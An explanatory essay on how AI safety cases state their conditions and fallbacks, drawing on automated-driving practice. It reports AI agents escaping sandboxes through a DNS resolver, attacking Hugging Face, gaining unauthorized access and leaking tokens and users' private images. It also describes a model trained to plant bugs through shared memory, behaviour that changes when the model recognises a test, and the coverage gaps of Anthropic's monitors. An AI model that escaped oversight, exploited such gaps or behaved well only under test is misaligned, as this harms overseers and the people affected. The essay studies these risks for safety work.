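Most safety claims concern many prompts. If P(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x, and p(x) is the probability of a harmful reply to it, then the overall probability of harm is:

p̄ = Σₓ P(x) p(x)

The same average can describe very different models. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful reply to any prompt, while another always gives a harmful reply to one prompt in a thousand and never to the rest. If all prompts are equally common, p̄ is 0.1% for both. An attacker needs about a thousand attempts on average with the first model. With the second, an attacker who knows one of the harmful prompts succeeds every time, but the developer could make the model safe by blocking those prompts.

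Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. They note that earlier studies estimated the risk by sampling prompts from datasets, without guaranteeing that the estimates were accurate. A developer who can draw independent prompts from the intended distribution could apply the zero-failure test to p̄ by generating one random reply to each prompt. The result would hold only for the method used to pick tokens, and would not show which individual prompts are safe.

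For a conversational system, the developer has to sample whole conversations, since the messages within one depend on each other. Old transcripts are a poor substitute, because a user's second message responds to the model's first reply. A new model may reply differently, and the user may then write something else. The developer needs new conversations with real or simulated users, and the resulting claim depends on how closely those users resemble the ones in deployment.

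### Whether success carries over to close variants

With the methods for language models described here, success on one prompt doesn't guarantee success on similar prompts. Grid methods for cars can cover a whole cell with one calculation because there is a limit on how quickly nearby states can move apart. The language model methods have no comparable limit for small changes in wording. *What's the Magic Word?* gives further reason for caution, because in its experiments adding a few tokens could make one of the least likely outputs the most likely.

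*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

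The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a family of question variants counted only if the model succeeded consistently across variants and repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%, so about one family in seven contained an inconsistency. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this measure. All five models scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they could solve these tasks but did not do so every time.

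The 85.8% figure does not isolate the effect of rewording, because a model can also fail when it sees exactly the same question again. The questions are also not a random sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so text-only assistants may be more consistent than the overall score suggests.

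The exam measures correctness, not harm, and each question stands alone, but its design could still improve safety tests. A developer could write a family of several versions of each risky request and count the family as a failure if any version produced a harmful reply. With enough randomly drawn families, this would bound the share of families that contain a failure among the tested versions, though it would not cover versions that nobody thought to write.

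## The deployment conditions that AI safety cases cover

Nobody can yet compute a safe set for a general-purpose AI model, so developers describe the conditions for their safety claims in words. Buhl and colleagues tie every safety case to a "given operational context", which is roughly the setting in which people use the system. For the most advanced models, this context is mainly who can use the model and how. It can be as broad as general release to the public.

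### What a safety case has to specify

Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers describe the model, its safeguards and its release, and specify which later changes the safety case allows and which require an updated case. Developers should also state any other limits, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around it), or an excluded use like medical diagnosis.

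Excluding a use from a safety case doesn't stop people from using the model that way. If the case excludes medical diagnosis but a tenth of a chatbot's users ask for diagnoses, the safety claim doesn't apply to those conversations. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer may have to explain how it will prevent excluded uses.

AISI includes training as well as deployment in the context, so a safety case can cover a training run before the model has any users. One of AISI's examples is a safety case for AI control, which means measures that should contain a model even if it tries to cause harm. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to break these measures. The developer has to specify the model's environment, the control measures and the limits on the red team, such as whether it can refine a jailbreak over many attempts. If the red team can't do this, its failure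 to break the measures is weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who can.

Buhl and colleagues, like Khlaaf, think that a wide context makes safety hard to assess. They expect that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications as models become more capable, unless assessment methods improve enough to keep the scope broad.

### Conditions in Anthropic's risk reports

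Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose as safety cases. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026) covers six ways in which its model Claude Mythos Preview could cause serious harm by acting against the company's intentions, such as planting flaws in code or copying itself to an outside server. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

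This judgement assumes a particular group of users. Anthropic's staff used the model widely, but only a few outside customers had access, so the company excluded harm through outside use from its analysis. It also excluded honest mistakes by the model and deliberate misuse by people. Releasing the same model to the public would therefore have required a new argument.

The model often worked autonomously and could use computing resources, but it could not manage access permissions. Anthropic acknowledges that these limits alone don't rule out any of the six kinds of harm. The claim therefore depends heavily on how the model tends to behave and how well the company monitors it.

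The monitoring was partial. For most staff, one AI monitor read the outputs of the most common agent software, including the model's written reasoning. A second monitor also read the prompts, but it checked only 25% of that software's actions, plus anything the first monitor flagged. For other software that used tools, it sampled 0.2%. An agent's prompt normally includes its earlier steps, so a harmful action early in a long task would probably appear in a later sample. A harmful last action would have a 25% chance of being sampled with the common software and a 0.2% chance with other software.

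Anthropic also knew of simple ways to disable the monitoring. It thought the model was unlikely to exploit them, partly because the model did not name them when asked to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses. The safety claim therefore depends partly on the model not knowing about them. Anthropic removed the details from the public version to keep them out of future search results and training data.

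The company published a broader risk report in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes what the report covers. The table compares the conditions in the two documents.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" |
| Users | Staff, with harm through outside use left out | Staff and outside users, including other AI developers and governments |
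| Monitoring | Most agent use by staff | Not all staff, nor all use of sensitive computing clusters |
| Date of the assessment | April 7 | July 15 |
| Risk from misaligned actions | Very low, but higher than before | Low |

The monitoring gap in the August column comes from the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which points out how much of the argument depends on coverage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

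The August report's central claim is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine oversight. Many of its other arguments treat the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that none occurred. Evidence that a model could hide misconduct would therefore weaken all of those arguments, even if the model, its users and its tools stayed the same.

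Safeguards can affect whether a safety claim holds as much as the model itself does. Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters and Mythos 5 was available only by invitation. In the system card, which describes both models' abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far above the older Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing software exploits. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its filters detected such requests and passed them to the older model. A safety claim that specifies only the weights would cover both systems despite this difference.

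A stated condition can also be false without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. The 133 million contractor chats in The Next Web's headline are another example of a missing safeguard. A developer therefore has to write down the conditions its safety case covers and check that they hold during operation.

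### What the EU's code requires

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it, while xAI has signed only the part on safety and security. Developers who don't sign can show compliance by other means, but the Act's obligations still apply to them. The Commission was due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

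The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the most advanced models. Before releasing one, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on it. Three of the chapter's measures deal directly with covered conditions:

- **Measure 7.2** requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, along with the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold.
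- **Measure 4.1** requires a safety margin in the judgement that the risks are acceptable.
- **Measure 7.6** requires an updated report if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. One such ground is that a condition listed under Measure 7.2 has arisen.

Measure 7.2 calls for a list of the conditions that would end the claim's validity, not a complete list of those under which it holds. For Mythos Preview, the listed conditions might include general release and further fine-tuning (additional training on selected examples). Unforeseen conditions would not be listed. This resembles the permissive mode for operational design domains, in which unlisted conditions count as inside the domain. Measure 7.6 partly compensates because it also applies to unlisted changes in the model's abilities, tools or uses, and to serious incidents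 involving a similar model, but only if the developer has grounds to suspect a problem.

The safety margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous once it can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 20% in testing. If the developer allows 10 percentage points for weak testing and another 10 for better prompting after release, the estimate rises to 40%. A new tool that adds 15 points would then bring it to 55%, past the limit. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but leaves the figure to the developer. The braking car's margin is easier to justify because the equations of motion give the distance left after it stops.

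The timing of an update depends on what caused it. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If someone else publishes a jailbreak, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report, so people may be using the model while its justification no longer holds. A developer must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed.

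### A coding agent with shared memory

A customer can also change the conditions by building something new around a model. Suppose a software company has a safety case for a coding agent, with the following covered conditions:

- the model version is fixed;
- the agent has no internet access;
- each task lasts at most eight hours;
- a monitor checks every action;
- the case is valid for 90 days.

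The company plans three deployments within the 90 days.

| Deployment | Does it meet the listed conditions? | Does the case cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| One 6-hour task | Yes | Yes |
| The same task with web access | No | No |
| Ten 6-hour tasks that share a memory file | Each task does | Not without further evidence |

The safety case gives no reason to think the task with web access is harmless, although it may be. The agent can then send the company's code elsewhere, and attackers can plant instructions on the pages it reads. The change therefore adds actions and disturbances that the company did not assess.

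The ten tasks are a problem because the company started every test with an empty memory file, while in deployment only the first task starts with one. The others start with whatever earlier tasks left in it, so together the ten tasks resemble a single 60-hour task more than ten separate ones.

For example, suppose that an agent's code must pass three security checks before release, and failure means releasing code without any security check. The agent can record in its memory file that a check gives false alarms, and later tasks will skip that check. Tests show that the agent adds at most one check to the file per task. Each test starts with an empty file, so at least two checks remain in use throughout the task and every test ends safely. But if three tasks share the file and each adds a different check, no checks remain.

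The company could fix this by including the memory file in the state. A task that starts with at most one check in the file is safe, because it can add at most one more, which leaves at least one in use. A task that starts with two is unsafe. The company could therefore add the condition "the memory file lists at most one check at the start" and inspect the file before every task. It could not run all ten tasks without inspecting the file, because the file might list two checks after the second task.

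Alternatively, the company could prove that each task ends in a state from which the next can safely start. Let M be a set of permitted memory files, m the file at the start of a task and m′ the file at the end. The company needs to show that:

∀ m ∈ M: the task causes no failure, and m′ ∈ M

If the first file is in M, the first task is safe and leaves a file in M, so the second task is safe too, and so on for any number of tasks. The same reasoning applies to an invariant set. The tests established only the first half of the condition, for an M containing just the empty file. If the software erased the file after every task, the second half would also hold. Limiting the file to at most one listed check would also work, and would let the agent keep some of its memory.

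Neither half is likely to hold with certainty for a real agent. Suppose that, from any file in M, a task has at most a 0.1% chance of causing harm and at most a 1% chance of leaving a file outside M. Over ten tasks, the chance of harm is then at most 10 × 0.1% + 9 × 1% = 10%. The second term counts only nine tasks because no task starts from the file that the tenth one leaves. Nine of the ten percentage points come from the chance of leaving a file outside M, which a test that records only harm would not measure.

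In a test of this kind of problem, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked in several separate sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, a set of tests for harmful tendencies, did not detect this behaviour, although audits had succeeded in all three earlier exercises of this type. A separate system that monitors the model's actions did detect it. Anthropic notes that such a model would do no harm in the ways the company currently uses models internally, but that a new tool or new agent software could change this.

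Erasing the memory file may not be enough either, because an agent can leave notes for its successors in code comments or test files. The relevant state therefore includes everything that an agent can write during one task and a successor can read during a later one.

### Where the comparison with a safe set is weaker

The example has an exact answer because each task adds at most one check. Nobody knows such a rule for a real coding agent, so the company would have to estimate it from tests. An eight-hour limit might then mean only that the longest test took eight hours. It wouldn't show that a nine-hour task is dangerous, or that every task under eight hours is safe.

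Users also change what they do. Suppose nobody finds a jailbreak during testing, but someone publishes one 40 days after release. The model, its tools and its safeguards have not changed, yet requests that the safeguards used to block may now succeed. Unlike the bad weather that can take a car outside its operational design domain, attackers deliberately search for gaps in a model's safeguards. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat a new jailbreak as a possible reason to update the safety case.

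Fine-tuning changes the dynamics themselves. Anthropic states that a model's alignment is "very sensitive" to the details of fine-tuning, so its findings about Mythos Preview do not automatically apply to similar later models. It plans to repeat the analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change the result, but it must judge which runs those are before doing the full analysis. Requiring a new safety case for every new version would avoid that judgement but take much more work.

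Some developers use a model's capabilities to decide whether an existing report covers it. A pilot report by Anthropic (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and set out when the analysis would also cover later models with similar capabilities and risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. This rule makes sense if the argument is that a model can't do something dangerous, because a weaker model presumably can't do it either. It works less well for an argument about a model's tendencies, because a weaker model with different fine-tuning could be more prone to cause harm.

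The way people use a model can also change gradually. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its conclusions could be invalidated by broader autonomous deployment, a jump in capabilities, or new ways of reasoning. Staff who start by reviewing every change an agent makes may review fewer as they come to trust it. Unless the safety case sets a minimum level of review, it may be hard to tell when they have left the covered conditions.

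### Being tested as a hidden condition

A model may behave well because it believes it is being tested. The safety claim then depends on that belief, a hidden condition that often holds in tests but may not hold in deployment. An operator cannot check what the model believes as easily as whether it has an internet connection.

Suppose a developer runs 4,603 tests without a failure. By the earlier formula, this supports a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 99% confidence, provided that the model behaves the same way in use. If the model recognizes 90% of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 460 tests are informative about real use, and they support a failure rate of at most about 1%. This limit is valid only if the unrecognized tests are representative of real use and the developer knows how many there were. If the model recognizes every test, the results give no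 upper limit.

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists several open questions for safety cases, including how far test results carry over to deployment and whether future models could deliberately underperform in tests of their abilities. The EU code includes such underperformance in its definition of deception. Under the code, developers should also use tests whose results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

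Anthropic used three methods to reduce the problem for Mythos Preview. The most important was to study records of real work by its staff, which contain no tests for a model to recognize. But ordinary work may include few strange or extreme situations. For example, the model trained to misuse shared memory would have behaved well in these records, because Anthropic's staff were not using models in the way that triggered its bugs.

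Anthropic also suppressed signals inside the model related to recognizing tests, then repeated some of its evaluations. The model became modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Some of its good behaviour in the original tests may therefore have depended on recognizing them. Anthropic made some tests more realistic by giving the model real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's own code, but it did not suppress the signals in these most realistic tests.

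Anthropic concludes that the overall risk from this problem is low. Records of real use support this conclusion well for everyday internal work. For rare and extreme situations, Anthropic has to rely more on suppressing the signals, and it has no direct evidence that this would reliably reveal a model that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real.

### Whether to write the conditions down anyway

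Explicit conditions are useful even when nobody can prove that every deployment within them is safe. Because Anthropic named the models in its February report, METR could tell that the report did not apply to Mythos Preview. The company with the coding agent can also see that web access requires a new assessment. Buhl and colleagues add that an explicit argument makes it easier to trace the consequences when evidence changes, for instance because a safeguard stops working. They recommend that developers keep measuring what the case assumes, for example by comparing a filter's actual success rate with the estimated one.

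A safety case can have clear conditions and an unsound argument. METR knew exactly which models the February report covered, but found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence.

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to how AI developers use safety cases. They say these cases usually argue that a model is safe to release because the developer could not find a serious problem with it. They compare this with aircraft engines, which engineers test in ways that include simulating bird strikes. Those tests are only one part of the argument for an engine's safety. An engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm.

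Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A list of covered conditions could encourage this. Someone at the software company might tick all five conditions for each of the ten tasks and approve the deployment without asking what the tasks share. Feakins and colleagues instead want developers to first identify hazards, then try to eliminate them or reduce their risk, and document any remaining risk.

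An engineer who had treated the coding agent's memory as a hazard might have designed the software to erase it after each task. The safety case could then rely on how the software works as well as on the absence of bad test results. This approach is harder to apply inside the model, where nobody can identify a component that stores an unwanted tendency and remove it. Feakins and colleagues expect formal mathematical methods to be hard to apply to networks this complex.

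Their criticism also applies to some cases more than others. Buhl and colleagues already recommend building a case during development and updating it after release, although Feakins and colleagues find their discussion of this too brief. Anthropic's April update covers training in some detail. Before training, the company checked its training tasks for flaws that might reward bad behaviour and fixed many of them, but it reports that it missed some flawed tasks and trained the model on them. Anthropic did not think its errors posed a significant risk with Mythos Preview, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

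## What happens at the boundary

Developers also have to decide what a system should do when it is about to leave the conditions its safety claim depends on. This response, called the fallback, can fail too, and in some accidents it caused the harm.

### Three boundaries

At the edge of a viability kernel, few safe actions remain. The only safe action for a car 50 m from the wall at 28.3 m/s on the dry road is to brake fully and keep braking. Past the edge, a crash is certain if the model has no disturbances. If it includes them, the worst disturbance can force a failure, though a milder one may not.

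The safety evidence doesn't cover a system outside its declared domain, but leaving that domain is not necessarily harmful. If a car's ODD only covers speeds up to 25 m/s, driving at 26 m/s on an empty, dry road is not particularly dangerous, but the manufacturer hasn't shown that it is safe. A system that leaves its declared domain often has time to respond slowly and carefully, whereas a system at the edge of its kernel does not.

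The third boundary is a monitor's estimate of either of the other two, and it is the one the software acts on. If the distance sensor can read up to 2 m too high, a car that needs 39.1 m to stop has to start braking when the sensor shows 41.1 m. Errors about a declared domain are harder to allow for, because a camera's failure to recognize snow can't be expressed as a distance and added to the margin.

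### The margin for a delay

The formula for the braking car assumes that the brakes act immediately. If τ seconds pass first, the car travels a further vτ metres at its original speed, so it can stop in time only if:

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

At 25 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 39.1 m to stop if it brakes without delay. A delay of half a second adds 12.5 m, which raises the total to 51.6 m. With that delay, a car that starts 50 m from the wall is no longer safe and hits it at 5 m/s.

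The delay adds more to the stopping distance if an untrusted controller is driving in the meantime. If that controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes take over, the car reaches 26.5 m/s and needs 56.8 m in all to stop. A safety filter has to account for the worst action available during the delay, unless something else limits what the controller can do.

The same reasoning applies to any fallback, whose own safe set may be much smaller than the viability kernel. The monitor has to trigger the fallback while every state the system could reach before the fallback takes effect is still in the fallback's safe set. Waiting until the edge of the kernel is too late unless the fallback is the best possible policy and acts at once.

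### Handing over and stopping

SAE's J3016 standard calls the end point of a driving fallback a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre that takes the vehicle there is usually called a minimal risk manoeuvre. At SAE's Level 3, a person in the vehicle has to be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help.

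UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets times for these steps. The system first asks the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, it must intensify the warning within four seconds. It may start the minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it may start immediately. It then switches on the hazard lights and slows the car, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

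These rules make the handover gentle, but it needs a long stretch of road. The table gives the distance a car at 25 m/s covers before it stops.

| Fallback | Distance |
|---|---|
| Full braking at 8 m/s², no delay | 39 m |
| Full braking after half a second | 52 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² after half a second | 91 m |
| Request to the driver, no response for 10 seconds, then braking at 4 m/s² | 328 m |

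The last fallback works only if the system detects the edge of its domain 328 m ahead, or can drive safely for some distance beyond it. A map can show the end of a motorway that far ahead. For planned events, Regulation 157 requires the system to ask the driver to take over early enough that the car can still stop before the event if the driver never responds. A sudden downpour comes without that warning, so the system must be able to cope with rain for at least as long as the handover takes, even if its ODD excludes rain.

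An obstacle that appears 60 m ahead leaves no time for a handover. The regulation therefore has a separate emergency manoeuvre for imminent collisions, in which the system may brake harder. Hard braking works from more states than gentle braking but disrupts the traffic behind more. A designer can use both by having the system brake gently first and then hard if that isn't enough, as long as the car is still within the safe set for hard braking when it switches.

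### Missed exits and false alarms

A monitor that triggers early will often trigger when nothing is wrong. Let q be the probability that the system has left its safe conditions, H the cost of missing this and C the cost of an unnecessary fallback. Acting is the better choice when qH > (1 − q)C, or equivalently when:

q > C/(C + H)

If a missed exit is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should act at any probability above 1%. Alarms just above that threshold will be false about 99 times in 100 but still worth raising. A graded ODD, with its warning zones, reduces the problem because a weak signal can trigger a less disruptive response first. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs, which let some harmful text through or refuse too much harmless text, depending on the threshold.

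Making the fallback less disruptive lowers C, which allows a more sensitive monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole course of a long task, where a single action might look innocent. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of the user's time. The weakness is that the person who judges the alarm also wants the task finished.

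OpenAI made pausing a training run the default response to an unresolved alarm. Under rules that Fortune (2026) reported in August, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately. The run can therefore continue for up to an hour after detection.

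The formula treats C as a fixed number, which is wrong when many systems fall back at once. One taxi that stops for no reason is a nuisance, but several hundred stopping in the same city on the same evening can block its streets.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo operated about 1,000 driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The worker sends advice but does not steer, and the car waits until the advice arrives.

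This worked for several hours. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). At about 5 p.m., however, requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and the answers took longer. Even a small excess of requests creates a queue. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. After ten minutes, 50 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request waits at its intersection for two and a half minutes.

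Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that many cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles and had asked the company to get them off the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company had the cars pull over and park so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves.

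Experts quoted by Axios suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the remote staff. Waymo later attributed the problem to the backlog of requests. Either way, the power failure that made the cars need remote advice also made that advice harder to get. Testing the fallback on an ordinary day, with one car and an idle remote worker, could not have revealed this.

Whether the fallback succeeded depends on the failure set. If failure means only a collision, waiting was a cautious choice. If it also includes blocking an ambulance, the safety of a stopped car depends on what the other cars are doing, so the state has to include those cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

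Waymo announced a software update that gives its cars more information about regional outages. This could reduce the number of requests the cars send about dark signals during a blackout. The update alone would not help in other kinds of emergencies.

### The Cruise pullover

In the Cruise accident, the car's fallback was to move when it should have stayed where it was. On October 2, 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) and reaching 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s). She suffered serious injuries.

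Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the car's software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane is sensible after many minor side impacts, because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.

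The car's state was therefore outside the pullover's safe set, and the software could not detect this. Fallbacks in general have this problem. A system often needs one because its model of its surroundings is wrong, and it must then use the same model to choose the right fallback.

Neither stopping nor pulling over is always safer. At the dark intersections in San Francisco, cars that pulled out of the way would have caused less trouble than cars that waited. When the software cannot determine which situation it is in, there is a case for starting with the action that still allows the other. A car can stand still for half a minute while a person looks at its camera images, and still pull over afterwards. But this also requires someone to be free to look.

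### Fallbacks for AI models

Developers who run a model on their own servers have more fallbacks than car makers do. They can respond to one message or withdraw the whole model.

| Fallback | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Refuse a request | The user can rephrase it or try another model |
| Halt an agent | Half-finished work, and programs the agent has already started |
| Remove tools | Harmful text, and any passwords the agent has passed on |
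| Restrict users | Misuse by those who still have access, and errors by the model itself |
| Revert to an earlier model | The earlier model's own flaws, and files the newer one has changed |
| Withdraw the model | Copies outside the developer's control |

Halting an agent can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a customer database to a new server by deleting the old copy and then writing the new one from its working memory. If the halt comes between these two steps, the data is lost. That state is outside the halt's safe set, so a developer who may halt the agent at any time needs one that never enters such a state. In this example, the agent could write and check the new copy before deleting the old one, so that at least one complete copy always exists.

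What an agent has started can also continue after its run ends, just as the car in Pandya and colleagues' stop-only test would have kept rolling after the simulation ended. For example, a payment the agent scheduled still goes out unless someone cancels it.

Reverting to an earlier model may be unsafe even though people have used that model for longer. Its safety case may have expired, or someone may have published a jailbreak since its release. The developer also has to keep the earlier model ready to run. That model may fail at tasks that customers' software now relies on the newer model to do.

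Restricting users worked as a temporary step for OpenAI in 2026. During limited internal use of a model for long tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not revealed. One cause was that OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, including on remembering instructions, and added the monitor that reviews whole tasks. It then restored access for a limited group.

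### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A more serious case began on September 20, 2026, when an OpenAI agent in training was doing a search task in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agent could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

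So the monitor worked, but the fallback did not. Under the August rules, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes of the alert unless they had established that it was a false alarm. Such a rule also needs a working stop mechanism and someone to check that the run has ended.

OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until October 1. It was the second pause in three months. The first followed a July incident in which thousands of its agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the security improvements after the July attack were insufficient.

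OpenAI set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and a red team had to attack the system again. The second condition matters because closing one gap is little evidence that there are no others. During the pause, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. It also decided not to resume training the model that had found the gap, and planned a new run with further alignment work.

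Three days before the pause ended, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. To end a pause, a developer would then need a new argument for safety, not just a repair of the last fault. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

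### Halting within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to public release. For research, they include a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

1. A monitoring system, itself an AI model, reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
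2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks the servers for more output from the model, they check whether it still has permission.
4. The servers refuse, and the job can go no further.

The delay arises in the third step because the servers briefly store recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is working to eliminate this delay. The check runs on the servers, so it does not depend on whether a researcher remembered to build a stop function into a program.

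As with the car, we can calculate the effect of a delay, but the result is the number of actions agents can take before they stop, rather than the distance vτ. If 1,000 agents each act every 5 seconds, they take about 7,000 actions in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents together, on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. At the same rate, they would take 70,000 actions in that time.

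A developer can allow for these actions in advance. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents can spend at most $1 per action, and their total spending must not exceed $50,000. The developer then has to order the halt when spending reaches $43,000, assuming the developer sees the total immediately. If the total arrives 15 minutes late, the agents could spend another $180,000 before anyone notices. No threshold would work in that case, and the developer would have to limit how fast the agents can spend.

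Detection usually takes longer than the halt. The September incident involved one agent, but the same timing for the group of 1,000 would give these figures:

| Stage | Time | Actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Until the alert | 15 minutes | 180,000 |
| Until a person acknowledges it | 3 minutes | 36,000 |
| Until Control Room stops the output | 35 seconds | 7,000 |

Reducing the halt to zero would remove only 3% of the total. Faster detection would help far more. So would letting the monitor stop a job without waiting for a person, which Control Room allows. The halt is still a large improvement on the failed shutdown in September. In two and a half hours, 1,000 agents would take 1.8 million actions.

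Model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. This suits research, where an interrupted experiment mostly wastes time and money. It would be riskier for a model that hospitals or emergency services relied on, because a fault in the control system would cut them all off at once, much as the blackout stranded Waymo's cars. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate means of taking down its public services.

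The available fallbacks also change as a model moves towards release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. OpenAI can still halt the model at that stage, but the model may already have sent a message or changed a program that other people use.

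### What no fallback can undo

Some harms remain after the model stops. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, a model published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The researcher can cancel the token to prevent further use, but cancelling it does not reverse anything someone has already done with it. In other incidents, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users to the internet. OpenAI can ask websites to delete the images but can't know who has saved them.

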